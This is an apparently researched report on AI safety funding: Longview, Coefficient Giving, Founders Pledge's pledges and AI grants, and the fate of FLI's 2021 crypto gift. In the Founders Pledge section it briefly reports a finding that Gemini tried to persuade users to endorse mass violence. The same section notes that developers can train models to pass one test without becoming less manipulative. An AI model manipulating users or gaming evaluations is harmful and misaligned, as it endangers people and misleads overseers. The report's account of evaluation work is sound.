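Longview is now closing the fund. Donations that reached Giving What We Can by 30 September 2026 will go into a final round of grants, and Longview plans to publish a last report by the end of the year. Longview says that a public fund covering several causes needs a lot of time and attention, and that it is better at advising major donors. This is easy to believe, because in four years the fund granted less than 5% of what Longview says it directed in 2025 alone, and Longview had to explain the fund's choices to thousands of people.

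Longview suggests that donors move to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, although it has not studied that fund in depth. The suggestion is a little circular because the Risks and Resilience Fund has given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Donors who move will now depend on the other recipients that the Risks and Resilience Fund chooses.

Longview Philanthropy sends reports on its private funds only to donors, and says this lets it support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. The argument is strongest for security work. If a group is looking for weaknesses in how an AI company protects its models, a public description of the grant could help an attacker. The argument is weaker for projects that are merely likely to fail, because Longview could publicly explain why they were worth funding, as other funders regularly do.

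When the Emerging Challenges Fund closes, Longview will also lose its main source of public reports on individual AI grants. The small fund gave outsiders an occasional but unrepresentative sample of Longview's judgement, because the fund's legibility test excluded the kinds of projects that are hardest to assess.

### How much money Longview directs

Longview Philanthropy has reported three totals for the money it directed in 2025. Its late-2025 fundraising post said more than $50 million had gone to over 50 projects. A staff member later put the total at more than $60 million, over twice the 2024 total, and an August 2026 job advertisement listed it as more than $75 million. Manifund interprets the $60 million figure as covering AI safety and the $75 million figure as covering all causes.

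On that reading, the figures are consistent. The first was probably incomplete, because many donors give in December for tax reasons. The difference between the other two would be money for work on nuclear risk, biosecurity and other causes. Longview's nuclear team helped launch a $10 million group of funders in 2025, which may explain part of the gap. But both of those figures are minimums, so their difference is only a rough estimate of what the other causes received.

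Most of the $60 million seems to have come through advice to donors. The Frontier AI Fund had paid out $11.1 million by September 2025, less than a fifth of that total. It may have paid out much more in the last three months of the year, but donors probably still made the final decision on most of the money.

Longview originally aimed to move $200 million in 2026, which it said would make it the second largest funder in the field. It has since taken down the page with this target, and the August advertisement said only that the year would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Longview may have removed the page because it had finished hiring, so the removal is weak evidence that it has lowered its target. The claim about second place looks doubtful either way, because Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million.

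### Whether advice changes where money goes

A hypothetical donor plans to give away $10 million next year. Without advice, she would give $6 million to AI safety groups she already knows and $4 million to her old university. Longview persuades her to give all $10 million to AI safety groups it recommends. Longview can fairly say it directed $10 million, but AI safety groups gain only $4 million more than they would have otherwise. The benefit of redirecting the other $6 million depends on whether Longview's choices are better than hers would have been. If Coefficient would have funded some of Longview's choices anyway, part of her gift only frees Coefficient's money for something else.

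Donors who use the lighter service already accept the case for AI safety, so most would probably have given to it anyway. Longview mainly affects which groups they choose. The richest donors often know little about AI risk when they arrive, and some might otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated. Longview probably has its largest effect on these donors, but that effect is also the hardest to prove, since a year of meetings and reading can change someone's mind in many ways.

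Longview Philanthropy argues that its donors can fill gaps that the largest funders leave, and that this can make their money "several times more valuable" than existing funders' money. Some projects cannot get all the money they need from the largest donors. Others need a particular kind of donor, such as one from a particular country, or would benefit from having more funders so that they don't depend too much on any one.

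The argument is plausible, but "several times" is Longview's own estimate, made before Coefficient's budget grew so much. A project that Coefficient could not afford in early 2025 may be easy for it to fund now. Gaps that depend on the donor's identity last longer. For example, Coefficient's larger budget doesn't help a group that can only accept money from European donors.

Longview could be worth its cost without changing most donors' plans. If Open Philanthropy's grant of almost $16 million covers two years of running costs, it provides about $8 million a year. Longview directed about $75 million in 2025. If 11% of that would otherwise have gone to something Open Philanthropy considers worthless, Longview moved as much money to useful work as the grant provides in a year. The threshold is higher in practice because other donors also pay for Longview's work, but even 20% or 25% would be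 a modest requirement. Helping donors who would have funded AI safety anyway choose better groups would also count in Longview's favour.

Records of what donors intended before they met Longview would be the best evidence of whether it changes their giving. Longview could ask each new donor to write down a plan, then publish the combined difference between the plans and the eventual gifts without naming anyone. The main public evidence is that Longview Philanthropy has introduced three donors to the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, and all three signed. This is much weaker evidence, because they may have been close to signing already and the pledge doesn't commit them to any cause.

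### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't learn much from the published totals. The Frontier AI Fund's page gives the number of organisations the fund has supported but not their names, and Longview offers the full report only to people considering gifts of more than $100,000.

Tax returns don't fill the gap, because much of the money never passes through Longview. Impala's *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, a charity database page, puts the US charity's 2024 grants at only $455,100, to five recipients. An AI model wrote that summary, so it is a weak source, but a low figure makes sense when donors give directly to grantees. Their gifts appear in the records of many separate foundations and donor-advised funds, which don't show that Longview suggested them.

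Giving What We Can, an independent organisation, evaluated Longview as a grantmaker on catastrophic risks and recommended Longview's public fund on that basis (*Longview Philanthropy*). It did not evaluate Longview's other roles, so its approval does not cover Longview's advice to donors.

Longview's clients can check more because they have its predictions and can compare them with what happened. But many of them came to Longview because they didn't know the field, so they may struggle to tell a failed project that was worth trying from one that Longview should have rejected. Longview could help everyone else by publishing how often its predictions came true. If events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, readers would learn something about its judgement without seeing any grantees' names. This would be much better than a total, though it would test Longview's forecasts rather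 than its choice of projects.

In a comment on Longview's 2025 fundraising post, one reader endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but declined to endorse the Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on AI welfare, adding that this opinion was weakly held. The reader expected the money to go to miscellaneous research and to bringing more people into the subject. They wanted the fund to start from the long-term outcomes it hoped for, such as a good future in which people kept control of AI, and work back to the grants most likely to produce them.

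The fund's manager replied that this was how he tried to work. He thought the critic's preferred projects would be near the top of his own list. But he also thought broader research and training were among the best ways to reach the same goal. Preventing AI from taking control was a lesser aim of the fund.

The critic was only partly reassured and still feared that new recruits would study whether today's AI systems are conscious or how to treat them better, and would rarely think about the enormous numbers of digital minds that might exist in the distant future. Another reply argued that society will eventually have to make a political decision about which minds to create, and that researchers who want to influence it will need a good reputation and relationships with the decision-makers. The reply added that researchers can start building both by working on present systems.

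That reply better explains how a new field gains influence, but it doesn't address the worry that people hired to study one question may never move on to the other. The fund's grants could show whether that is happening. The critic was judging the grants the fund seemed likely to make, and knew of no excellent project the fund had missed. Longview's private reports may address the criticism, but the critics can't read them.

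### Coefficient Giving as an adviser

Coefficient Giving began by advising one couple. When it changed its name in November 2025, it announced that it would offer free advice to anyone giving away significant sums. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said there was no firm minimum, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). He promised more opinionated advice than other consultants give. In practice, Coefficient looks for donors who give more than $250,000 a year, which falls between Longview's two thresholds.

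Coefficient Giving's services are very similar to Longview's. Its *Partner With Us* offers pooled funds, lists of recommended grants, help with running a foundation, and "learning journeys", which range from a reading list to months of regular meetings with experts. Some donors use these services to avoid building their own organisations. Anna McKelvey, whose husband co-founded the payments company Square, joined Coefficient's fund against lead poisoning. She told the Associated Press that joint funds save her from competing for staff and repeating other people's work.

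Coefficient Giving's partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025, the organization reported, and had about a dozen by the spring of 2026. Its advertisement for the job Joe Huston later took, *Managing Director, Philanthropic Advisory*, offered about $508,000 a year in pay and benefits. The director would build a separate advisory practice for the very richest new donors and increase the money from donors other than Good Ventures to more than $1 billion a year. The advertisement put that money at more than $250 million in 2025, while Berger's letter gave a minimum of $200 million.

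If Coefficient reached the $1 billion goal, it would direct five times as much outside money as Longview hoped to move in 2026, but much of it might go to other causes. In the two years before November 2025, outside donors gave more than $300 million on Coefficient's advice, mostly to global health. In the job advertisement, AI safety and biosecurity are a key part of the new director's work, but neither has a target. A donor who comes to Coefficient interested in AI might become more interested in another cause, such as malaria, while Longview's donors choose largely between different catastrophic risks.

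Tuna says most of Coefficient's outside partners are not part of the effective altruism community, which shaped much of Coefficient's thinking. If so, Coefficient may be reaching people who would not otherwise have found these causes, and its advice could greatly affect where their money goes. But the question of what donors would have done anyway applies to its totals too.

Coefficient publishes incomplete lists of its grants, so outsiders can study its choices more easily than Longview's. Longview offers donors a second opinion, which is valuable to those who want to fund what Coefficient has overlooked or rejected. The two will increasingly compete for the same clients, even though Coefficient pays part of Longview's costs. Coefficient seems relaxed about losing clients. In its advertisement, it says it could count as a success if a donor takes its advice for a while and then sets up an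 independent foundation. Founders Pledge, another adviser, tries to reach donors before they sell the companies that will make them rich.

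## Founders Pledge and promises to give before a company is sold

The founder of a young company may own shares worth $50 million on paper but have little money to give away. The shares usually become cash only when someone buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. Founders Pledge, a non-profit based in London, asks founders to decide well before then how much of the money will go to charity. It began in 2015 within Founders Forum, a network of European technology entrepreneurs, and has more than 2,300 members in over 45 countries. Its members support many kinds of causes, and AI safety seems to get only a small part of their donations.

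### What members promise

According to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*, a founder who joins promises at least 5% of what they personally make from their shares. The average is over 10%, and some people promise everything. The company's board and investors don't have to approve, because the promise covers only the founder's own money. People who are already rich can promise a fixed sum, and venture capitalists can promise part of their carried interest, their share of a fund's profits.

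Members can set a higher percentage for larger windfalls. Suppose a founder promises 10% of her first $20 million and 50% of anything above that, and then makes $30 million. She owes $2 million on the first part and $5 million on the rest. If the company fails and she makes nothing, the pledge is void.

It is less clear what happens if a founder sells the company and doesn't pay. An older description, EA Funds' *Founders Pledge General Fund*, calls the promise "legally binding". Founders Pledge's own FAQ calls it a "powerful intention-setting mechanism" and mentions no penalty. Hoble, in *The top five reasons why founders hesitate to pledge*, reassures founders that signing takes two minutes and that they don't have to give anything until they are ready. Even if a court would enforce the agreement, Founders Pledge has a good reason not to sue, since it needs members to recommend it to their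 friends. Members probably keep the pledge mainly because of conscience and reputation, and reputation matters less for those who pledge anonymously.

Members can give to any non-profit in the world, including one they started. Gifts to some US advocacy groups count towards the pledge, which could include some that argue for stricter AI laws, but gifts to candidates, parties and political action committees do not. The pledge sets how much members give but not which causes they support, so a founder can fulfil it without giving anything to AI safety.

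### How the money reaches charities

Founders can often give much more at the same cost if they donate shares before a sale rather than cash after it. Founders Pledge illustrates this with an imaginary Californian, Jessica, who expects to make $50 million from her company and wants to give away $5 million. If she gave cash after the sale, tax relief would reduce her cost to about $2.5 million. If she gave $5 million of shares before the sale, her cost would be only about $600,000, because she would also avoid tax on their rise in value. By the same calculation, she could give $16 million in shares at a cost of about $5 million.

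These figures date from around 2020 and depend heavily on where a founder lives. But they are a reason an adviser would want to meet founders early, since a founder who first thinks about charity after a sale has already lost part of the tax advantage.

A member can pay charities directly, use a private foundation or open a donor-advised fund with Founders Pledge, which then checks the charities and handles the paperwork. Opening a US account requires at least $10,000, and most grants to US charities must be at least $1,000. Members don't have to make grants right away. *Give more, better*, Founders Pledge's guide to the US accounts, describes one investment option as ideal for people who plan to start making grants in five years or more.

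The US accounts come in paid and free versions. Founders Pledge keeps the balance of a free account in a low-risk money market fund and puts any gain towards its own running costs. It therefore earns slightly more when members with free accounts take longer to give.

### Promised and paid

Founders Pledge members have given about one dollar for every seven they have promised. The table shows the organization's official totals for all causes. The April 2025 figures come from its *Our story*, and the latest figures, which have no exact date, come from its *Support our mission*.

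| Date | Promised | Given | Given as a share of promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $10.3 billion | $1.4 billion | 14% |
| April 2025 | Over $11.5 billion | Over $1.5 billion | 13% |
| March 2026 | Over $12 billion | Over $1.8 billion | 15% |
| Latest (2026) | Over $13.6 billion | $1.9 billion | 14% |

The remaining $11.7 billion includes pledges from many members who haven't sold their companies and so don't owe anything yet. Some never will, because their companies will fail. Others will give less than the amount counted in the total because their shares will lose value before they can sell them.

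These totals don't show how much money has come due. Payments of $1.9 billion would be an excellent record if members had made enough from sales to owe $2 billion, but a poor one if they owed $6 billion. Founders Pledge could make this clear by publishing the amounts due and paid each year, without naming anyone.

Members are also pledging money faster than they give it. In 2025 they made $1.5 billion of new pledges and contributed $359 million, so the unpaid total grew by about $1.1 billion. At that rate of giving, they would need more than 30 years to pay what they have already promised. A few large company sales could shorten this considerably, since founders tend to receive their money all at once.

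Even the money that members have "given" may not have reached a working charity. Founders Pledge uses the same $359 million figure for contributions and for money that members "moved" to the charitable sector, but it reports only $297 million in grants for the year. Most of the difference is probably still in donor-advised funds. Founders Pledge's *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of* (2025) gives the total donated as over $2 billion, which conflicts with the lower, later totals in the table.

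### Steering members who have no settled cause

Many founders know they want to give but haven't decided where. Founders Pledge's researchers look for unusually effective charities, and its advisers discuss the results with members. It advised 254 members and their families in 2025. Members who don't want to choose individual charities can give to one of its funds and let the staff decide.

Members follow these recommendations fairly often. About $193 million went to recommended charities and funds in 2025, equal to a little over half of what members contributed that year. Over the organisation's history, the proportion is closer to a quarter, based on the $493 million total in Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary*. That total includes gifts from the public, so the comparison is rough, but the advice seems to be influencing a growing share of the money.

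The fees on donor-advised funds also encourage members to grant to recommended funds, but only very slightly. A member with $5 million in a paid US account owes about $12,500 a year. If she grants $1 million to a recommended fund, she saves about $170 on that month's fee and a $35 processing charge. These savings are so small that conversations with advisers must influence members far more.

Some members say the advice changed their minds. Erik Byrenius, an investor, used to prefer charities with proven short-term results and now treats his giving as a portfolio of bets, most of which may fail. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* quotes him and one other member in support of this work. Founders Pledge chose the quotations for its own annual report, so they are poor evidence of how often advice changes members' minds. Advice can also lead people away from the funds. Gal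 Podjarny, a member's partner, says Founders Pledge helped the family realise that they wanted to be directly involved in projects, so they set up their own foundation.

Most of the large recommended grants are unrelated to AI. The largest ever, made in December 2025, was $23 million for DEPLOY/US, a long-term project to build up the climate field. Earlier that year, Founders Pledge raised over $13 million in six months for charities that had lost US foreign aid. Members contributed $10.8 million to its entire programme on global catastrophic risks, which covers nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, or 3% of their contributions to all causes.

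### The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

Founders Pledge had just over 1,700 members when it launched the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which also accepts money from the public. At launch, Founders Pledge described the fund as a way for donors to share the cost of projects that were too expensive for one donor or would look more credible with several backers. The fund was meant to complement the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations for use many years later.

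The new fund specialised in international stability because its staff thought relations between powerful countries affected many of the largest risks. One early idea was an agreement between countries on incidents involving autonomous military systems. The staff hoped such an agreement would reduce the near-term dangers of military AI and give governments a starting point for managing more advanced systems.

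Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* still describes cooperation between great powers as "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology". The fund therefore pays for unofficial talks among experts and former officials, who can keep meeting when their governments won't. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on such talks involving the US, so a $250,000 grant is large for this field.

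It also joins other funders when a project needs more than it can provide. In 2025 it set up a nuclear risk consortium with Longview, Carnegie and PAX sapiens. The consortium received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and chose 12 projects, worth $5.44 million in total.

Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* on the fund lists ten grants totaling $1.68 million. The largest, $400,000, paid for research on how to stop a nuclear war after it has started. Another $250,000 helped start talks on nuclear weapons between American, Russian and Chinese experts.

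But eight of the ten grants, worth about $1.39 million, were at least partly about AI. Even the research on ending a nuclear war covered the possible effects of AI agents and AI-assisted negotiation. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $250,000 for talks among experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The three Asian economies control much of the chip manufacturing that advanced AI requires, and had no regular forum for discussing AI's risks. The Arms Control Negotiation Academy received $100,000 to add AI to its courses, because most arms control specialists knew little about how quickly AI was improving.

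The fund's move towards AI was therefore well under way before 2026. In 2025, its AI grants mostly paid for people to meet, teach or write. In the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of its AI money paid for testing models and making the results easier to compare. The staff also changed. Christian Ruhl, whose research on nuclear war led to the $400,000 grant, co-led the fund until partway through 2026. Sammy Martin, who joined in 2025 after working on forecasts of AI catastrophes, wrote the public account of the new AI grants.

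### The five AI grants of early 2026

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling about $1.16 million. Members paid $200,000 of this directly, half to FAR.AI and half to Apart Research. The fund paid the remaining amount, about $965,000.

| Recipient | Amount | Work | Reason for the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people | The EU AI Office lacks the capacity to develop them alone |
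| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month task force on the same problem | The EU AI Office needed measurements before August |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of test results | Results from different developers are hard to compare |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work in the UK | Political support for the UK's AI safety work has weakened |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations | Groups duplicate work and contradict one another |

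The two largest testing grants depended on the EU AI Office gaining enforcement powers, which was due to happen on 2 August 2026. The office supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Founders Pledge expected it to be the first regulator that could force developers of these models to comply, but thought it had only the authority to act on manipulation and not the means to measure it.

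FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly for the same thing. Founders Pledge says Google responded by building its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for tests that FAR.AI is developing for an AI Office consortium. Apart's task force was working on manipulation for the same office.

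The EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 people, works on a problem that affects nearly every test. The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers used different settings and didn't record them. The coalition has designed a standard format for results, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has adopted it. The grant pays for a website where officials and researchers can compare results in that format.

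The other two grants went to groups that protect or coordinate existing work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is using polls and newspaper coverage to defend the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit, runs regular groups in which organisations share information and agree on plans. Founders Pledge thought this coordination was necessary after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks on its own, and dozens of groups had to prepare separate responses.

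### Whether small, fast grants help regulators

Founders Pledge claims that it can move faster than the largest funders and pay for things that governments can't. The Apart grant is the best evidence of speed, because the task force had only six months and a three-month wait for a decision would have used up half that time. The evidence is weaker for the fund as a whole. By early December 2025 it had granted about a third of the money it had received, although a lot of that money had arrived late in the year.

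It is less clear that regulators can't do this work, since they can hire contractors and Founders Pledge expects them to. A government contract can take a long time to arrange, so a donor can do a lot of good by paying for the first few months. If donors keep paying for years, they may only be saving governments money. A $500,000 grant can pay for developing a test, but not for the permanent staff who will have to run it on each new model.

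The FAR.AI grant looks weakest on this point. It was the largest of the five, but FAR.AI had raised more than $30 million from several funders and might well have found another $500,000. More than half the money went to FAR.AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, both of which Founders Pledge had already recommended to donors. The EvalEval grant fits the argument much better. A common format helps everyone who tests models, but no single developer or agency has much reason to pay for it, and $63,000 is too small a grant for many large funders to consider.

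The grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also pays for work a government body can't easily do, since a state institute would struggle to run a press campaign for its own survival. The Future Matters grant is the hardest to judge, because better coordination could prevent a lot of wasted effort but could also lead 130 organisations to make the same mistake at once.

Google's changes to Gemini are the best evidence that outside testers can get developers to change their models, but they came before this grant and before the AI Office had the power to require such changes. A developer can also train a model to do better on one published test without making it less manipulative in general. Founders Pledge published its account before 2 August, so it describes what the five grants were for, not what they achieved. The most convincing result would be the AI Office using one of these tests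 to make a developer change a model.

The fund is only partly independent of larger funders. Members and the public fund its grants, but Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn help pay Founders Pledge's running costs. Founders Pledge (2025) announced a $4 million grant from Coefficient for 2025 and 2026. That is about $2 million a year, or about a sixth of the $11.6 million in operating costs that Founders Pledge's *Our Impact Model* gives for 2025.

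### How the AI share could grow

Founders Pledge reported $297 million in grants to charities in 2025, or an average of about $148 million every six months. The five AI grants together were worth less than 1% of that six-month figure, and the DEPLOY/US grant alone was twenty times as large as the five combined.

Members also give to AI safety groups without going through the fund, but the amounts Founders Pledge can trace are small. Of the $10.8 million contributed to its catastrophic risks programme in 2025, $8.25 million was for the fund. The other $2.5 million or so covers the Patient Philanthropy Fund and direct gifts to charities the programme recommends. Even if all of that $2.5 million had gone to AI safety, it and the fund's eight AI-related grants would total only about $3.9 million, well under 1% of the field's estimated total for 2025. This figure excludes gifts to AI safety groups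 that Founders Pledge doesn't recommend.

The fund could make more AI grants without raising more money. It had $7.46 million in early December 2025, and the five grants used about 13% of that. Some of the rest has to pay for work on nuclear weapons and pandemics. Staff time may be a tighter limit, because the programme lists only three people. One of them also heads the whole research team, and another is a research assistant.

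A larger change would have to come from the members. If they had sent a tenth of their 2025 contributions to AI safety, the field would have received about $36 million, slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year. Advisers could encourage this by presenting AI safety as a standard option to founders who haven't chosen a cause. Those founders would then weigh it against Founders Pledge's own recommendations on climate and global health, which have longer records and results that are easier to measure.

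One very large sale could matter more than any of this. In April 2026 the AI researcher David Silver pledged all proceeds from his shares in his new company, Ineffable Intelligence. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) puts the expected amount at several billion dollars. But Silver has to make the money first, and the standard pledge would let him give all of it to causes other than AI safety.

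## What became of the Future of Life Institute's 2021 gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. FLI had started the year with net assets of $2.4 million. It recorded the gift at about $665.8 million, a figure people still sometimes quote as the size of its endowment.

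FLI never had that much to spend, and by the end of 2022 only $11.6 million remained in its own accounts. It had lost about $150 million on investments that year and granted most of the rest to other organisations, including two new charities run by its own directors. One of these, the Lightcone Foundation, now provides almost all of FLI's income. (It has no connection with Lightcone Commons.)

### What the tokens were worth

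A US charity that receives cryptocurrency normally records it at the market price on the day of the gift. Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, which reproduces data from FLI's tax return, lists $665.9 million of non-cash gifts for 2021, presumably almost all of it Buterin's tokens. But the market price applies only to modest quantities. Selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of a memecoin will probably drive the price down, and it may fall anyway before the sale is finished. FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales that year, equal to 19% of the recorded value of the gifts.

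Buterin says FLI raised around $500 million from the tokens, according to *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a short news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX. He had expected FLI to sell no more than $10 million to $25 million worth.

His figure is lower than the $542.3 million left after subtracting FLI's loss from the recorded value, but they could both be right. FLI also had $123.9 million of "other assets" at the end of 2021. If these were tokens it hadn't sold yet, its 2021 sales had raised about $418 million. Selling the rest for about $80 million in 2022, when cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, would have brought the total to about $500 million. FLI had only $28,400 of digital assets left by the end of that year.

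FLI's net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) were $537.1 million at the end of 2021. This figure includes the money FLI already had, $4.6 million of cash gifts and some investment income, but not the $16.1 million FLI spent during the year. It is the most useful starting point for tracing the gift because it shows roughly how much FLI still had to spend, invest or give away.

### FLI's accounts from 2021 to 2025

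The 2021 figures below come from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* and Intellispect. Later figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022, *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024, and *Financial Statements* for 2025. Investment results include interest and dividends and, for 2021, the loss on selling tokens.

| $ millions | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
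|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net assets at start | 2.4 | 537.1 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Gifts received | 670.5 | 0.02 | 4.9 | 21.1 | 45.2 |
| Investment results | –119.8 | –146.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grants | –13.5 | –372.7 | –9.2 | –7.3 | –26.7 |
| Own programmes and administration | –2.5 | –6.3 | –7.1 | –10.1 | –19.5 |
| Net assets at end | 537.1 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

FLI lost $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, or 28% of what it had at the start of the year, and earned $4.4 million in interest and dividends. Of the loss, $90.0 million came from selling assets for less than their recorded value, and $60.8 million came from a fall in the value of assets it did not sell. FLI had only $11.4 million of investments left at the end of the year, so it must have given most of the unsold assets away, and the recipients would have benefited from any later recovery.

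FLI's income since then has come almost entirely from the Lightcone Foundation. Lightcone gave it $4.25 million in 2023, $21.05 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025. The auditors note that one donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue in 2025. All its other donors together gave $36,821.

FLI's spending grew with these grants, from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. FLI doesn't build up savings of its own, and the $4.3 million it had at the end of 2025 would have covered about 34 days at that year's rate of spending.

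The table gives FLI's revised total of $9.2 million in grants for 2023. FLI first reported $9.9 million, but later moved about $658,000 of contracts and awards to another line in its accounts.

### The grants of 2022

FLI granted $372.7 million in 2022, more than ten times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence. At least half of the $372.7 million went to charities FLI had just set up.

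Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a page in a fundraising database, lists grants of $162,587,667 to the Lightcone Foundation and $25,025,000 to the Future of Life Foundation, but dates both to 2025. The recipients' own tax returns show that they received the money in 2022. Siviq, another site that republishes returns, lists the same amount for Lightcone that year, received from related organisations, and Cause IQ lists the same $25,025,000 for the Future of Life Foundation.

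Kindora seems to have put several years of grants under one date. It gives FLI's "annual giving" as $207.1 million, which is impossible for an organisation with the $21.3 million of revenue and $6.3 million of assets listed on the same page. It also dates FLI's 2021 grants to 2024.

The filings help to date another large grant on Kindora's list, $6.5 million from FLI to Lightcone. Lightcone's 2022 return does not include it. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* lists only $6.3 million in FLI grants for 2024, so the grant can't be from that year. It almost certainly dates from 2023, which means FLI gave Lightcone $6.5 million in the same year that Lightcone gave FLI $4.25 million. Only about $2.7 million of FLI's $9.2 million in grants that year went to other recipients.

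With those dates corrected, the $537.1 million that FLI had at the start of 2022 divides up as follows.

| Use in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grant to the Lightcone Foundation | $162.6M |
| Grant to the Future of Life Foundation | $25.0M |
| All other grants | $185.1M |
| Investment losses, minus income | $146.5M |
| FLI's own programmes and administration | $6.3M |
| Left at the end of the year | $11.6M |

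The recipients of most of the "other grants" are unknown. FLI's accounts for 2022 to 2024 show $389.2 million of grants, but Kindora's list covers only $207.1 million of them. Nearly all of the missing $182 million must date from 2022, because FLI granted only $16.5 million in the other two years combined. Kindora's list therefore omits the recipients of nearly half the money FLI granted in 2022.

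Some of the money may have gone into a donor-advised fund. FLI had already given $10 million in 2021 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that hosts such funds, for work "in support of FLI's mission". But US charities report grants like that on the same schedule as the grant to Lightcone, so this explanation would hold only if Kindora missed the grant to the fund.

It is also possible that the money went abroad. Every recipient on Kindora's list is in the United States, and charities report foreign grants on a separate schedule that usually doesn't name the recipients. No direct evidence supports either explanation. The best place to check is FLI's full Form 990 for 2022, which reports US recipients on Schedule I, grants abroad on Schedule F and transfers to related organisations on Schedule R.

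Any estimate of what is left of Buterin's gift could change greatly depending on who received the money. If another related charity received it, FLI may be able to draw on a second reserve as large as Lightcone's. If unrelated charities received it, FLI gave away a third of its fund in one year.

### The Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation

The Lightcone Foundation is a Nevada charity that began in 2022 and had no employees that year. Its four directors were Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who are also four of FLI's five directors. Lightcone counted only one of them as independent.

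Lightcone is legally a supporting organisation, meaning a charity that exists to support another charity. The charity it supports is the Future of Life Foundation rather than FLI, but it describes its grants to FLI as helping the Future of Life Foundation's mission. Siviq's data includes Lightcone's explanation that the two foundations have the same mission.

FLI gave Lightcone $112.6 million of publicly traded securities and about $50 million in other forms. Lightcone made one grant in its first year, $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Lightcone told the tax authority that the grant set up a donor-advised fund, and that Lightcone "closely advises and monitors" what happens to the money. At the end of 2022 Lightcone still had $147.7 million, of which $129.5 million was in publicly traded securities, $11.6 million in stakes in private companies and $6.5 million in hedge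 funds.

Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists nine more grants, totalling $46.0 million and all dated 2026. Two of them, $4.25 million and $21.05 million to FLI, match the gifts in FLI's accounts for 2023 and 2024, so the others probably date from those years too. Lightcone also gave $10.75 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $8.0 million to the Improve the News Foundation and $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation, which FLI lists as a related organisation.

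Lightcone's latest balance is less certain because Kindora lists four totals for it without labels. If they are in the same order as the totals on Kindora's page for FLI, Lightcone had $174.4 million in assets and $34.1 million in expenses in its latest year. That year is probably 2024, since the $21.05 million grant to FLI would account for much of the spending.

For its assets to reach $174.4 million by then, Lightcone would have needed investment gains of about $66 million in two years, or 45% of its assets at the end of 2022. US shares rose by more than that over the same period, so a fund invested mostly in shares could have made such gains. But Imperigo's *Nonprofits & Foundations in Sparks, NV* lists $78.7 million for Lightcone, also without a label or a date. The $147.7 million for 2022 is the latest figure that clearly comes from a tax return.

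If the $174.4 million figure is right, Lightcone gave about a quarter of its assets to FLI in 2025. Without investment gains or other grants, Lightcone would have had about $129 million left at the end of the year.

Even less information is available on the Future of Life Foundation. It received its $25.0 million in 2022 and earned about $11,000 on it that year, the last year in Cause IQ's figures. It has been active since then, as FLI's accounts show that the foundation owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other shared costs at the end of 2025.

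### Whether FLI has an endowment

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has no endowment in the strict sense, which is money that a donor requires a charity to keep and invest. FLI's *Finances* describes Buterin's gift as "unconditional", and its accounts have shown no donor-restricted assets in any year since the gift arrived.

FLI uses the word "endowment" more loosely. It says part of the gift "serves as an endowment", and that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and spending in 2025. Accountants use the second phrase for money that a board has decided to invest for the long term but can later choose to spend in full.

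Most of the money FLI refers to seems to belong to Lightcone. FLI's web page describes the $45.2 million from Lightcone as a withdrawal from savings, while its audited accounts record it as a gift from another charity. Both descriptions are reasonable, but someone who read only the accounts might think FLI depended on an outside donor who could leave at any time, and someone who read only the web page might think FLI held the money itself.

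On its 2022 return, Lightcone reported all $147.7 million of its net assets as donor-restricted, even though Buterin had attached no conditions to his gift. The restriction presumably came from FLI, which seems to have been Lightcone's only donor, and it may mean only that Lightcone has to spend the money on its stated mission. Lightcone also reported that it held no endowments, including any set up by its own board. So in 2022 it was not describing its money the way FLI does now, though it may have answered differently since.

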